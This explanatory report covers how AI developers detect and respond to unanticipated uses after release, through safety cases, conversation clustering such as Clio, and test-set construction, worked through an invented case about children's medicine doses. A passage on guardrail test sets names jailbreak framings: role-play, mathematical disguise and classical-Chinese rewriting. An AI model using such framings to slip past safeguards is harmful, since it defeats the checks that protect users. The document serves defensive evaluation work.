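# Responding to newly detected uses of AI systems: re-testing, restriction and revision of the safety case

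## What a safety assessment assumes about use

Before releasing an AI system, developers assess whether it is safe enough by measuring what the model can do, searching for inputs that make it fail, and deciding which safeguards to add. This work depends on assumptions about who will use the system and for what, since nobody can test every question that millions of people might type. Once the system is public, the developer can see how people use it, and sometimes those assumptions turn out to be wrong. Responding to a newly detected use means working out whether the difference matters. If it does, the developer can test the system on the new use, change or restrict it, or revise the argument that it was safe to release.

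In October 2024, Anthropic launched a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer desktop, and the case shows why developers keep monitoring use after release. Staff had already mapped the risks and attacked the system in tests, but *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company still thought it impossible to anticipate every way the feature could go wrong. So staff analysed a large sample of conversations in which the model was operating a computer, and used the results to refine the safeguards.

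### Claim, argument, evidence, assumption

A safety case is the standard written form engineers use to argue that a system is safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, and carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted it. The definition cited in the paper ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case therefore covers a system only in its stated use and setting.

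In its simplest form, a safety case has three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues set out this structure for the UK's AI Security Institute. A safety case also relies on assumptions that it does not prove. A deployment assumption is one about users or use.

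*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what the parts might look like for an advanced general-purpose model. The claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model lacks the capability to do harm on that scale. The evidence comes from capability tests, reports from outside attackers and consultations with experts. The assumptions include limits on how much the model will improve through a year of better prompting and tools, and through a set amount of further training. Once the model passes those limits, the developer has to prepare a new case. The same structure works equally well for smaller harms, such as a wrong medicine dose.

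Real safety cases split the main claim into smaller ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) divides the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into two: that the model gives attackers no extra help with conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. In a fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which had to hold, 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If the argument also depends on an assumption about users, confidence in that assumption is one more factor in the product. If the assumption fails, the main claim may still be true, but the argument no longer supports it. Safety engineers call this kind of reason for doubt a defeater.

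Safety cases remain unproven for AI. Researchers at the AI Security Institute concede that nobody yet knows how to write a robust argument that a frontier system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports that critics in older industries think the method can create a false sense of assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence either way. Feakins and colleagues criticise most writing on frontier AI for treating the safety case as a justification for the moment of release. In aerospace or defence, engineers maintain it from the start of development until they decommission the system. A safety case that is not maintained after release is poorly suited to assumptions about use, which can be true on release day and false six months later. Even a rough safety case is useful, though, because it records those assumptions so that other people can notice when one stops being true.

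### The operational design domain

In automated driving, the term for the stated use and setting is the operational design domain. The standard SAE J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, defines it as the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for. *Setting AI in context* (2022) quotes the definition, which includes environment, geography, time of day, and features of the traffic or road. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself, but perhaps only in one district or in certain weather. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that a Level 5 vehicle should cope with any road conditions a human driver could manage.

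The operational design domain limits how much the engineers must test and justify in the safety case, and it determines when the vehicle must change how it operates. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) states that a vehicle that can no longer meet its domain's requirements must activate a fallback and, where necessary, bring itself into a "minimal risk condition", a lower-risk state.

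Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the operational design domain to general AI models, where it means the conditions (users, tasks, settings, tools) under which the developer claims the system is safe. Khlaaf lists categories for the developer to fill in: the field of application, the people involved, the interfaces, the assets at stake, and protected characteristics such as age. She points out that a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Aviation authorities likewise approve a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She concludes that assessing the risk of a general model is intractable without a defined domain, because the model has too many applications, and that a developer should therefore carry out a separate risk assessment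 for each intended use.

Developers of chat assistants have mostly not worked that way, because people value a general assistant for helping with things its makers never listed. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues expect such models usually to be released widely, to many users with open-ended uses. They agree with Khlaaf that no one can assess every risk scenario individually, and they accept that developers may have to fall back on safety cases for specific applications. But they argue that, where assurance is possible, a wide scope is good for both the developer's revenue and the public. A developer who takes this view ends up with a loosely written domain, such as "adults using a general assistant for lawful purposes", and a test set that samples a few parts of it.

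The looseness creates a gap between what a developer permits and what it has tested. A usage policy lists forbidden uses and a test set contains examples of expected ones, so a new use can break no rule while resembling none of the tested examples. An automated car has a fallback for when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, but a chat assistant answers an unfamiliar kind of question the same way as a familiar one unless the developer has built a classifier (a model that labels inputs or outputs) to catch it.

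People ordinarily use AI assistants to ask about other people's health as well as their own, so a safety assessment can be wrong if it assumes that users are describing their own symptoms. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant from January 2026. One in seven conversations about symptoms or existing conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, an ageing parent or a partner. Infant and child health made up 6.8% of the symptom questions. The pattern varies from place to place. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that between 46% and 64% of health conversations were about the user's own health. In Nigeria, 11% of women's conversations about health concerned a dependant,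 compared with 1% of men's.

### What an analysis of traffic delivers

Developers learn about such uses by analysing the conversations passing through the service. In Clio, Anthropic's tool for this, a model first reads each conversation and notes its attributes, such as the task the user wanted done. The software converts these descriptions into lists of numbers, placing similar descriptions close together, and a standard algorithm, k-means, divides them into groups. A model then reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary for it. Finally, the software sorts the groups into a hierarchy, and an analyst browses them on a map, coloured by size, growth rate or other attributes.

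The analysis produces a list of usage clusters, which are groups of conversations it found to be similar. Each cluster has a description, a size and, if the developer repeats the analysis, a growth rate. The method is cheap and fairly accurate. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the correct high-level category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

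A cluster does not show whether a use is safe, though, because its title describes the subject of the conversations and not the quality of the answers. Analysts can colour the map with scores from existing safety classifiers, which helps with harms that the developer already had in mind. Even for those harms, the scores can be wrong. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged people polishing their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players comparing monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A low score is weak evidence that an unexpected use is safe. Clio also cannot establish what a user intended or did afterwards, and it tends to miss rare events. Tamkin and colleagues therefore treat its output as leads that need further validation before anyone bases a decision on them.

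Detecting a possibly unsafe use and establishing that it is unsafe take different kinds of work. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a language model score the answers in 15,555 health conversations from 1 to 7 against a fixed rubric. About one conversation in five contained an answer that scored 3 or lower, which they count as high-risk, and unsafe guidance on medication or dosage was a recurring fault. When they repeated the scoring and gave the model what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe in isolation now looked unsafe for the person asking. No clinician checked the scores, and the users were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, so the figures are estimates of risk in one sample and should not be generalized to all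 ChatGPT users. Still, many ratings changed between the two rounds while the topics stayed the same, so a cluster description, which contains only the topic, is not enough to judge whether the answers are safe.

### An invented example

The rest of the discussion uses one invented case, with invented numbers, to keep the arithmetic in one place. A company runs a general assistant that handles 10 million conversations a week. Its safety case for health questions is simple:

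- Claim: the service gives no more than 1,000 flawed health answers a week. A flawed answer is one that breaks the company's written standard for health conversations, and the company counts at most one per conversation.
- Evidence: a test set of 10,000 health questions, on which the model gave 10 flawed answers, a failure rate of 0.1%. None of the questions concerns a child's dose.
- Argument: the test questions resemble the real ones, so the same rate should hold in live use. The service has about 480,000 ordinary health conversations a week, and 0.1% of 480,000 is 480.
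- Assumption: the people asking are adults with questions about their own health.

Given its assumptions, the safety case is reasonable. Ten failures are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Even the top of that range would mean about 880 flawed answers a week, which is under the limit.

Then an analysis of traffic finds a cluster titled "caregivers asking for children's medicine doses", which has grown from 2,000 conversations a week to 20,000. The company could easily have missed it, because it makes up only 0.2% of the service's traffic and 4% of its 500,000 health conversations. A weekly sample of 100,000 conversations would have contained about 20 of these at the start and about 200 now. The 20 might well have been grouped into a larger cluster about children's health.

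The caregivers have broken no rule. They are adults, the usage policy allows health questions, and wanting to know how much fever medicine to give a toddler is about as legitimate a reason to ask as there is. But they are not asking about their own health, so the assumption no longer holds for them. If the 0.1% rate carried over, the new cluster would add 20 flawed answers a week, for a total of 500, and the claim would survive comfortably. The company has no evidence that it does carry over. A child's dose often depends on body weight, and liquid medicines come in different strengths, so a model can do well on adult questions and still get these wrong. (The 0.1% itself is a round number for easy sums. The real conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella scored did far worse, on a different standard.)

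At this point the company knows how large the new use is and how fast it is growing, but not how often the answers are flawed. It can respond in several ways and would probably combine them. The times below are rough guesses for this invented service. A larger organisation, or one with an outside regulator, might take much longer.

| Response | Time to apply | How easily undone | What it leaves unresolved |
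|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching the cluster | None | Nothing to undo | Whether the answers are flawed |
| Build a test set from the new use, or red-team it (search deliberately for failures) | Days to weeks | Nothing to undo | Caregivers get the same answers in the meantime |
| Add a classifier that blocks dose questions or routes them elsewhere | Days | Easily: the company switches it off | The questions it misses, and the harmless ones it catches |
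| Change the usage policy | Days | Easily | Caregivers who never read the policy |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | With difficulty: going back to the old model also discards its other improvements | Whether the training made other answers worse |
| Restrict or pause the product for this use | Hours to days | Easily in software, less so with users who have left | Where caregivers go for an answer instead |
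| Revise the safety case | Weeks | Easily: the old text still exists | The answers themselves, which a document does not change |

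## Deciding whether a new use needs a response

An analysis of a large service's traffic can turn up thousands of clusters, and most of them need no response. To find the few that do, a developer can confirm that a cluster is real, check whether existing tests cover it, estimate how often the answers fail, multiply that rate by volume and severity, and then choose a response and a deadline. The checks that take the least work come early, so most clusters drop out before expert review.

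### Is the cluster real, and do existing tests cover it?

A cluster can misrepresent what people are doing and how many are doing it. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the model summarising each conversation can misread slang or invent details, and that a cluster's title may not fit every conversation in it. The same behaviour can also be split across several clusters. In the invented example, caregivers might be asking for doses in more than 20,000 conversations a week, with the rest in clusters about fever or teething. A cluster can also grow even if people's behaviour hasn't changed, because the software may divide the traffic differently from one month to the next.

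To check, the developer can draw a random sample from the cluster and count how many conversations fit the title. It can then apply the same definition of the use to both months' traffic and compare the counts. It should also count separate accounts, because a single script can produce thousands of conversations. For the invented company, assume these checks find no problems.

Reading the sample raises a privacy problem. Tamkin and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a few authorised staff may read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its usage policy. The caregivers have broken no rule, so such an arrangement would not obviously cover their conversations. A developer can have a model read the sample or ask users to share their conversations, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse. This example assumes that the company's terms allow trained reviewers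 to read anonymised health conversations.

The developer then checks whether its existing tests cover the new use. A test on the same topic is not enough, since a question about an adult's dose of a fever medicine does not test whether the model asks for a toddler's weight. If the hypothetical company already had a recent test on children's doses, it could use that result and perhaps stop there. It has no such test, so it has to run one to measure how the model handles these questions.

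### Estimating how often the answers fail

The reviewers draw 400 conversations at random from a week's 20,000 and mark them against the company's written standard. They find an undesired response (a "flawed answer" in the safety case's terms) in 24 of them. That is 6%, 60 times the rate on the old test set.

A different 400 conversations would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed rate p in a sample of n, its limits are

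(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.06 and n = 400, the interval runs from 4.1% to 8.8%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), works badly when failures are rare. If the reviewers had found none at all, it would have given an interval of zero width, as if 400 conversations could prove that the model never fails.

How many conversations to review depends on the decision. The safety case allows 1,000 undesired responses a week, and ordinary health questions already account for about 480, which leaves about 520 for the caregivers. That is 2.6% of their 20,000 weekly conversations, so the company mainly needs to know whether their failure rate is above or below 2.6%. Twenty-four failures in 400 conversations, or 6%, are enough to show that it is above. Three failures in 50 would also be 6%, but with an interval from 2.1% to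 16.2%, so the rate could be on either side. No failures in 400 would have shown that the rate was below 2.6%, since the upper limit would then be just under 1%, or about 190 undesired responses a week.

The interval accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled, not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly failed one in 50 sound answers, only about 16 of the 24 failures would be real, and the weekly number would be closer to 800 than 1,200. Having two people review each conversation independently would show how large this error is likely to be.

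### Volume and severity

The company can now redo the sum in its safety case with the new use included. All the figures are invented.

| Use | Conversations a week | Failure rate | Undesired responses a week | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary health questions | 480,000 | 0.1% | 480 | 260 to 880 |
| Children's medicine doses | 20,000 | 6% | 1,200 | 810 to 1,750 |
| Both | 500,000 | 0.34% | 1,680 | |

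The total of 1,680 exceeds the tolerated 1,000. Even with both rates at the bottom of their ranges, the total would be about 1,070. If the model has been failing at 6% all along, the service passed its limit when the cluster reached about 8,700 conversations a week, well below its present size.

The count treats all undesired responses alike, whether an answer omits a reminder to read the label or gives ten times the right dose. The company could get a better measure by multiplying volume, failure rate and the average harm of a failure. Average harm is the hardest of these to estimate, because the company can see the answer but not what the caregiver did with it, but even a rough scale helps. If 3 of the 24 undesired responses recommended a dose high enough to injure a child, the company would estimate about 150 such answers a week, with a range from about 50 to 440. Estimates from the sample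 are least precise for the most serious failures, and a company that found even a few of them would have good reason to review more conversations and to set a separate, much lower limit for dangerous doses.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Retraining the model might take ten weeks. At 1,200 undesired responses a week, the model would give 12,000 in that time, or more if the cluster kept growing. The company could add a classifier within days to block or reroute dose questions. The main argument for taking a quick, reversible measure on incomplete evidence is that the company can switch the classifier off if the alarm proves false, but cannot take back an answer that a caregiver has already followed.

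Even a reversible measure does harm while it is in place. Blocking every question in the cluster would prevent 1,200 undesired responses a week but also withhold 18,800 sound ones, or about 16 for each undesired response prevented (10 to 24 across the range of the estimate). So blocking makes sense only if the average undesired response does at least 16 times as much harm as the loss of a sound answer. That seems likely if many of the failures are overdoses, but unlikely if most are missing reminders.

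When the evidence is weaker, the harm must be more serious to justify blocking. Suppose the company had reviewed only a handful of conversations and thought the failure rate was equally likely to be 6% or close to zero. It would then expect blocking to prevent 600 undesired responses a week and withhold about 19,400 sound ones, or about 32 sound responses for each undesired one.

The harm from a restriction also depends on what caregivers do instead. A caregiver who rings a pharmacist loses ten minutes, but one with a feverish child at three in the morning may guess the dose. A milder measure may be the better interim choice. For example, the assistant could ask for the child's weight and the strength of the medicine before it gives a dose, which keeps most of the benefit of answering. Developers sometimes prepare narrow measures in advance. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes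 an option, built before a launch, to disable a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse.

False alarms harm people when the response falls on individual users. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned about 1,700 bans. These figures do not give an error rate, because they cover bans from every kind of enforcement and leave out wrongly banned users who never appealed. If that half-year was typical, though, there are at least thousands of mistaken bans a year.

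Whatever the company chooses needs a deadline. It might allow three days for the interim measure and four weeks for a proper test set, after which someone has to renew the measure or remove it. Otherwise a temporary block can become permanent because nobody is responsible for ending it. A decision to do nothing also needs a condition for reopening it. If the reviewers had found no failures in 400, the cluster could have grown to about 55,000 conversations a week before even the upper limit on the failure rate put the claim at risk. The company could have agreed to reopen the decision at that number.

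### The precedent in drug safety

Medicines regulators have a similar problem. They approve a drug based on trials in selected patients, and doctors then give it to people the trials did not include. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out how regulators and companies should handle the warnings that follow, which it calls signals. A signal is information that suggests, with enough likelihood to justify checking, that a medicine may be causing an effect nobody had linked to it or that a known effect has changed. A shift in the age of the people affected counts as a change.

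The procedure runs as follows:

- Detection: staff look for signals in reports of suspected side effects, in studies and in the scientific literature.
- Validation: they check whether regulators already know of the effect, how strong the evidence is after removing duplicate reports, and how much it matters clinically. Children and unusual patterns of use, such as overdose or medication error, count towards clinical importance.
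- Confirmation: a designated expert or a lead country decides within 30 days whether the signal needs discussion at European level.
- Prioritisation: the agency's safety committee weighs severity, reversibility, the number of patients exposed, the consequences of stopping treatment and the alternatives available.
- Assessment: companies normally have two months to supply further data, and the committee has another two months to evaluate it.
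- Recommended action: the committee can ask for new warnings, a further study or an inspection, among other things, or decide that routine monitoring is enough.

The invented company's decision follows much the same order. The guideline also allows interim measures before a formal assessment is finished. It gives companies three working days to notify the authorities of the most urgent problems, and its advice is not to overload that channel with less urgent information.

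Europe's mature system for monitoring the side effects of medicines discards most of its alarms at an early stage. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), which covers the European database of suspected side effects, the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals during 2025. They closed 894 (74.4%) as not validated and sent 33 (2.7%) to the safety committee. Including signals from member states, the committee considered 60. Of these, 26 led to changes in the information given to doctors and patients, 12 needed only routine monitoring, and 21 were still under evaluation at the end of the year. One led to a referral, a formal European review, because older people had needed hospital treatment after receiving a live chikungunya vaccine. The figures do not show how many of the 894 closed signals were real.

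More screening does not necessarily help. From 2018 the agency ran a pilot in which drug companies also searched the database for signals about selected substances. By the end of 2025 the companies had submitted 61 separate notifications. Regulators judged 13 of them valid and confirmed one. A European regulation of July 2025 removed the requirement to send these notifications, and the pilot ended. The agency planned to update the 2017 guideline accordingly.

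The analogy between drugs and AI is limited because a drug signal usually starts from a suspected injury, while a usage cluster starts from a new use, often with no report of harm. With a drug, it is hard to work out whether it caused the injury. With an AI assistant, reviewers can see in the log whether it gave a wrong dose, and the developer can count the conversations precisely. But reviewers rarely learn whether a child received the dose, so the developer has very little idea how many injuries occurred.

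Another difference is that a drug's active substance stays the same during the four months or more that the committee spends on an assessment, whereas a developer may replace its model in that time. A failure rate measured on the old model is weak evidence about the new one. The cluster may also have grown to several times its earlier size. A developer that copied the regulators' timetable would often finish too late, but their sequence of steps would still be useful.

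European drug regulators pool reports from all manufacturers in one database, which held 31.2 million of them at the end of 2025, and people outside the company decide whether a signal deserves attention. An AI developer mostly examines its own traffic and, unless a legal trigger applies, decides for itself whether the problem is serious enough to act on. Its commercial interest in keeping a popular use running is a reason to write down the limit of 1,000 before anyone counts the failures. The drug regulators' most common remedy, a new warning, is also less suited to AI. Doctors and pharmacists can read the warning and act on it for their patients, but a caregiver using a chat assistant has no such intermediary.

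### What Anthropic's analysis led to

Anthropic's 2024 account of Clio, by Tamkin and colleagues, is a detailed public record of a developer acting on clusters of conversations, including through enforcement against accounts. In late September 2024, the company found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the usage policy, but the coordination between accounts did, and staff could see it only after Clio had grouped the conversations. They removed this network, a second one that used a single elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. People investigated each case before acting. Anthropic said it took no automatic enforcement action on the basis of clusters alone, because a cluster might include users who had done nothing wrong.

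The company also monitored use more closely when it expected surprises. In the months before the 2024 US elections, staff had Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting, ran Clio on them, and examined the clusters. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led to further runs, limited reading by staff and, in some cases, account removals, mostly for campaign work that the policy forbids. Anthropic reported about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, including warnings, but did not attribute them all to Clio. The computer-use launch had prompted similar monitoring. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, later described another monitoring method for that feature and presented it as early research.

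Clio's third use was to find errors in the company's safety classifiers. A model gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5, and Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed (correlation 0.71), and staff looked at the clusters where the measures differed. For example, the classifiers were flagging harmless programming questions related to security, but flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison treats the model's score as correct, so it cannot reveal errors that the model and the classifiers share. Anthropic said the findings helped it improve the classifiers, but did not report how much their error rates fell.

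Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) says that Clio, classifiers and the summarisation method helped investigators find and ban the accounts behind its case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and cyber attacks, and says that the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

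Nearly all of these cases involve people who were breaking the rules, and the usual response was to ban them. One exception is relationship advice, which Anthropic chose as a domain to fix by retraining. The caregivers in the invented example would probably have scored low on both concern and classifier flags, so a search for disagreements between the two would have missed them.

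## Building a test set from a cluster of conversations

The invented company marked 400 conversations and found that its assistant gives a flawed answer to about 6% of questions about children's doses. That figure describes answers the current model has already given. If the company retrains the model, or instructs it to ask for the child's weight, it will want to put the same questions to the new version and mark the answers by the same rules. To do this, it needs a test set, which is a fixed collection of inputs with a scoring rule.

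### Hard sets and representative samples

The company first has to decide what the test set is for, because the purpose determines which conversations belong in it. To estimate how often the model fails in live use, the company needs a representative sample, drawn at random from the cluster. To see whether a new version is better than the old one, it can use a hard set of conversations likely to make the model fail.

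A hard test set needs fewer items to reveal an improvement. On 300 random conversations, the company's model would give about 18 flawed answers. A fix that halved the failure rate would cut that to about 9, and luck might explain some of the difference. On 300 hard items that the model fails half the time, the same fix would cut the failures from 150 to 75, far too large a drop to be luck. But the 50% failure rate on the hard set doesn't measure how often caregivers get a flawed answer.

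*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic way to build a hard test set from clustered prompts. The software, BenchBuilder, started with 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. It removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then scored each prompt out of seven, giving one point for each quality it had, such as specificity or complexity. BenchBuilder discarded prompts that scored below six and topics that averaged below five. The researchers picked 250 of the roughly 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each, making a set of 500. Scoring all 200,000 prompts cost about $500.

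They wanted the selection to distinguish good models from slightly better ones, and it did. They repeated the exercise on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The selected prompts separated 86.7% of model pairs with confidence, and the random ones separated 75.6%. Agreement with human rankings, on a measure that gives credit only for confident comparisons, was 88.6% for the selected prompts and 36.4% for the random ones.

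The same filter would be a poor choice for the caregivers' questions. "How much paracetamol for a two-year-old?" is specific and practical, and it needs accurate medical knowledge, but it is neither complex nor creative. It would probably score four out of seven and be excluded. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects. A safety test needs questions on which failure is likely or would be seriously harmful, and many of those are short and plain.

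Developers have other ways to find such questions. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, a 2026 paper on evaluating conversational AI, describes a method in which a model reads each logged conversation and rates every user message on whether the next answer could change the user's progress and whether a weak and a strong assistant would probably answer it differently. OpenAI describes a tool, LASER, that combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. The invented company could look for questions similar to those that led to the 24 flawed answers its reviewers found.

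The test set should include more than the current model's mistakes. A model's answers vary between attempts, so even an unchanged model would get some of those questions right the second time, and a new version would look better than it is. The company can reduce this bias by running the old model again on the finished set and using that result as the baseline.

Representative samples have a different weakness, which is that they need many items to rule out rare failures. Suppose a revised assistant answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a single flaw. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. For any sample of n items without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from −ln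 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. (The Wilson interval puts the limit at 1.3%, because it divides the 5% chance of error between its two ends.)

With 20,000 conversations a week, a rate of 1% would mean 200 flawed answers. That is within the 520 that remain for caregivers under the safety case, but staying within that limit would not make the assistant safe if the 200 answers recommended overdoses. To show with a random sample that the assistant gives fewer than 10 dangerous doses a week, or 0.05% of answers, the company would need to test about 6,000 items and find no dangerous doses. Testing it on hard questions that invite overdoses would find the problem sooner but could not show how common it is.

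### From the cluster to the items

Whichever set the company wants, it needs a written boundary for the use, so that two people would sort the same conversation the same way. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells a guardrail (a classifier that screens what users type and what the model answers). Software groups unfamiliar conversations and passes a cluster to Sangfor's security staff once it has at least 30 conversations. The staff decide whether the cluster is a new kind of harm and, if so, write a description with a boundary. The boundary for help with gambling depends on whether a text advances gambling. Advice on how to bet falls inside it, while an analysis of gambling's social harms falls outside, even if it uses the same words.

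For the caregivers, the boundary might be "an adult asks whether, how much or how often to give a medicine to a child under 12". Staff would then have to decide whether to include borderline cases, such as questions about vitamins or a teenager asking about a younger brother.

The next step is to sample across the cluster's subgroups. A random sample of 300 conversations might contain only a handful of questions about babies under three months, for whom mistakes have the worst consequences. The usual remedy is to set a minimum for each subgroup, but even a large dataset can fall short of these minimums. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) divided 30,312 usable conversations into 68 cells and aimed for at least 50 in each. Twenty-seven cells had too few, including three with no real conversations, so the study added about 900 synthetic starting points to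 fill the gaps. It had also filtered out conversations about acute crises, and a safety team that did the same could lose the cases it most needs to test.

Setting a minimum number of test items for each subgroup distorts the overall failure rate unless the company corrects for it. Suppose conversations about babies under three months make up 2% of the cluster but 60 of the 300 test items, and the model gives flawed answers to 12 of those 60 and to 14 of the other 240. The unweighted failure rate is 26 in 300, or 8.7%. To estimate the failure rate in live use, the company has to weight each subgroup by its share of the cluster, which gives 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 5.8% = 6.1%.

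Duplicates in a hard set waste space and give one weakness too much influence. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of the items in AdvBench, a widely used safety test set, were near-identical to another item. But a representative sample should keep duplicates, so that a question many caregivers ask appears as often as they ask it.

A test item should usually include the earlier conversation. A caregiver may have mentioned the child's weight three messages before asking about the dose, and an assistant tested on the final question alone would lack that information. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers given with and without the earlier conversation in two collections, and found that leaving it out often changed the answer materially in both. The effect was nearly twice as common in the commercial collection as in PRISM, a research dataset, so a developer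 cannot assume that a rate measured on someone else's conversations applies to its own.

Staff then remove or rewrite personal details, such as names, addresses and the name of a child's nursery. They have to keep the child's weight, the medicine and its strength, or change them together, because these details determine the right answer. If a rewriting model changes 9 kg to 12 kg, the correct dose changes too, so the experts should write the expected answer after the rewriting.

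### The standard, the harmless cases and the grader

For children's doses, the experts would be paediatric pharmacists or doctors, who write down what an acceptable answer must contain and must never contain. For instance, the assistant must ask for the child's weight if the caregiver has not given it, and must never recommend more than the maximum dose on the label. Having two experts mark the same 50 answers separately is an easy way to find rules that are too vague. The items should include borderline cases, since clear ones do not test the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), a study of how people refine instructions for a model, used small final tests that each had 8 borderline items and 12 clear ones. Nine of the clear items broke no rule.

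The harmless items matter most when the fix involves a refusal or a block. An assistant that refused every question about children's medicine would get a perfect score on a test that counted only recommended overdoses. To catch this, the company adds questions that look almost the same but call for a direct answer. One might be, "The pharmacist said 5 ml. How do I measure that without a syringe?" The assistant should answer it without asking for the child's weight.

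Sangfor's results show how much a test can miss without such cases. On role-play requests, its original guardrail caught 97% of the harmful items but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. On gambling requests, it caught only 43% of the harmful items and blocked 18% of the harmless ones.

Ming and colleagues published six test sets, one per threat, drawn from Sangfor's live traffic between April and June 2026. Staff wrote extra harmless cases where the traffic contained too few.

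| Threat | Harmful items | Benign items |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 1,039 | 898 |
| False claims about which country a territory belongs to | 2,034 | 1,795 |
| Dangerous advice presented as safety advice | 128 | 56 |
| Help with gambling | 357 | 399 |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 1,260 | 643 |
| Harmful requests disguised as mathematics | 413 | 497 |

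The sets are unusually useful because developers seldom release test data from live traffic. But they contain hard cases, and their proportion of harmful items does not reflect the proportion in Sangfor's traffic. Ming and colleagues describe the items as harmful cases that the guardrail missed and harmless ones it wrongly flagged. This cannot be true of every item, because the original guardrail caught nearly all the harmful role-play. The smallest set supports only weak conclusions about false alarms. By the rule of three, a guardrail that allowed all 56 benign items could still block about 5% of similar harmless messages. "Harmful" here means breaking Sangfor's standard, which follows the content rules of the country where its product operates and prohibits, for example, denying fundamental state institutions.

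Marking every answer by hand is slow, so most developers use a model as the grader. They need to check its grades against the experts' first, and its errors matter more as the failure rate falls. Suppose the invented company's grader wrongly fails 2% of sound answers and misses 10% of flawed ones. If a fix cut the true failure rate to 0.5%, the grader would still fail 2.4% of answers, and about four in five of those would be sound. With a set of 300, a pharmacist can check every answer the grader fails and a random sample of those it passes.

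Checking a model against other models is weaker evidence than checking it against people. Li and colleagues validated GPT-4-Turbo's scoring of prompts by comparing it with the majority vote of three other models on 200 prompts, and found 85.6% agreement. No person labelled those prompts, so the comparison would miss errors that the models share. They also found that a model judging answers preferred longer ones. When they told a Llama model to give more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, but the gain disappeared once they corrected for length and formatting. A model with that bias might pass a long, well-presented medical answer that gives the wrong dose.

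### Keeping the test independent and comparable

If the developer trains the model on the test items, a good score may show only that the model has memorised them. The score is also less reliable if staff use the set to decide what training data to write or to choose the best of several versions. The winning version will then have been partly lucky on those items. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes the making of a small Tamil language model, treats a set used in either way as a measure of the chosen model, not an independent test. The project kept a separate set of 100 prompts sealed until it had fixed the final version. It stored these prompts only as hashes, short fingerprints that don't reveal the text but let anyone confirm later that it hasn't changed. It also recorded two later uses of the sealed set, which matters because a set becomes less independent each time someone acts on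 its result.

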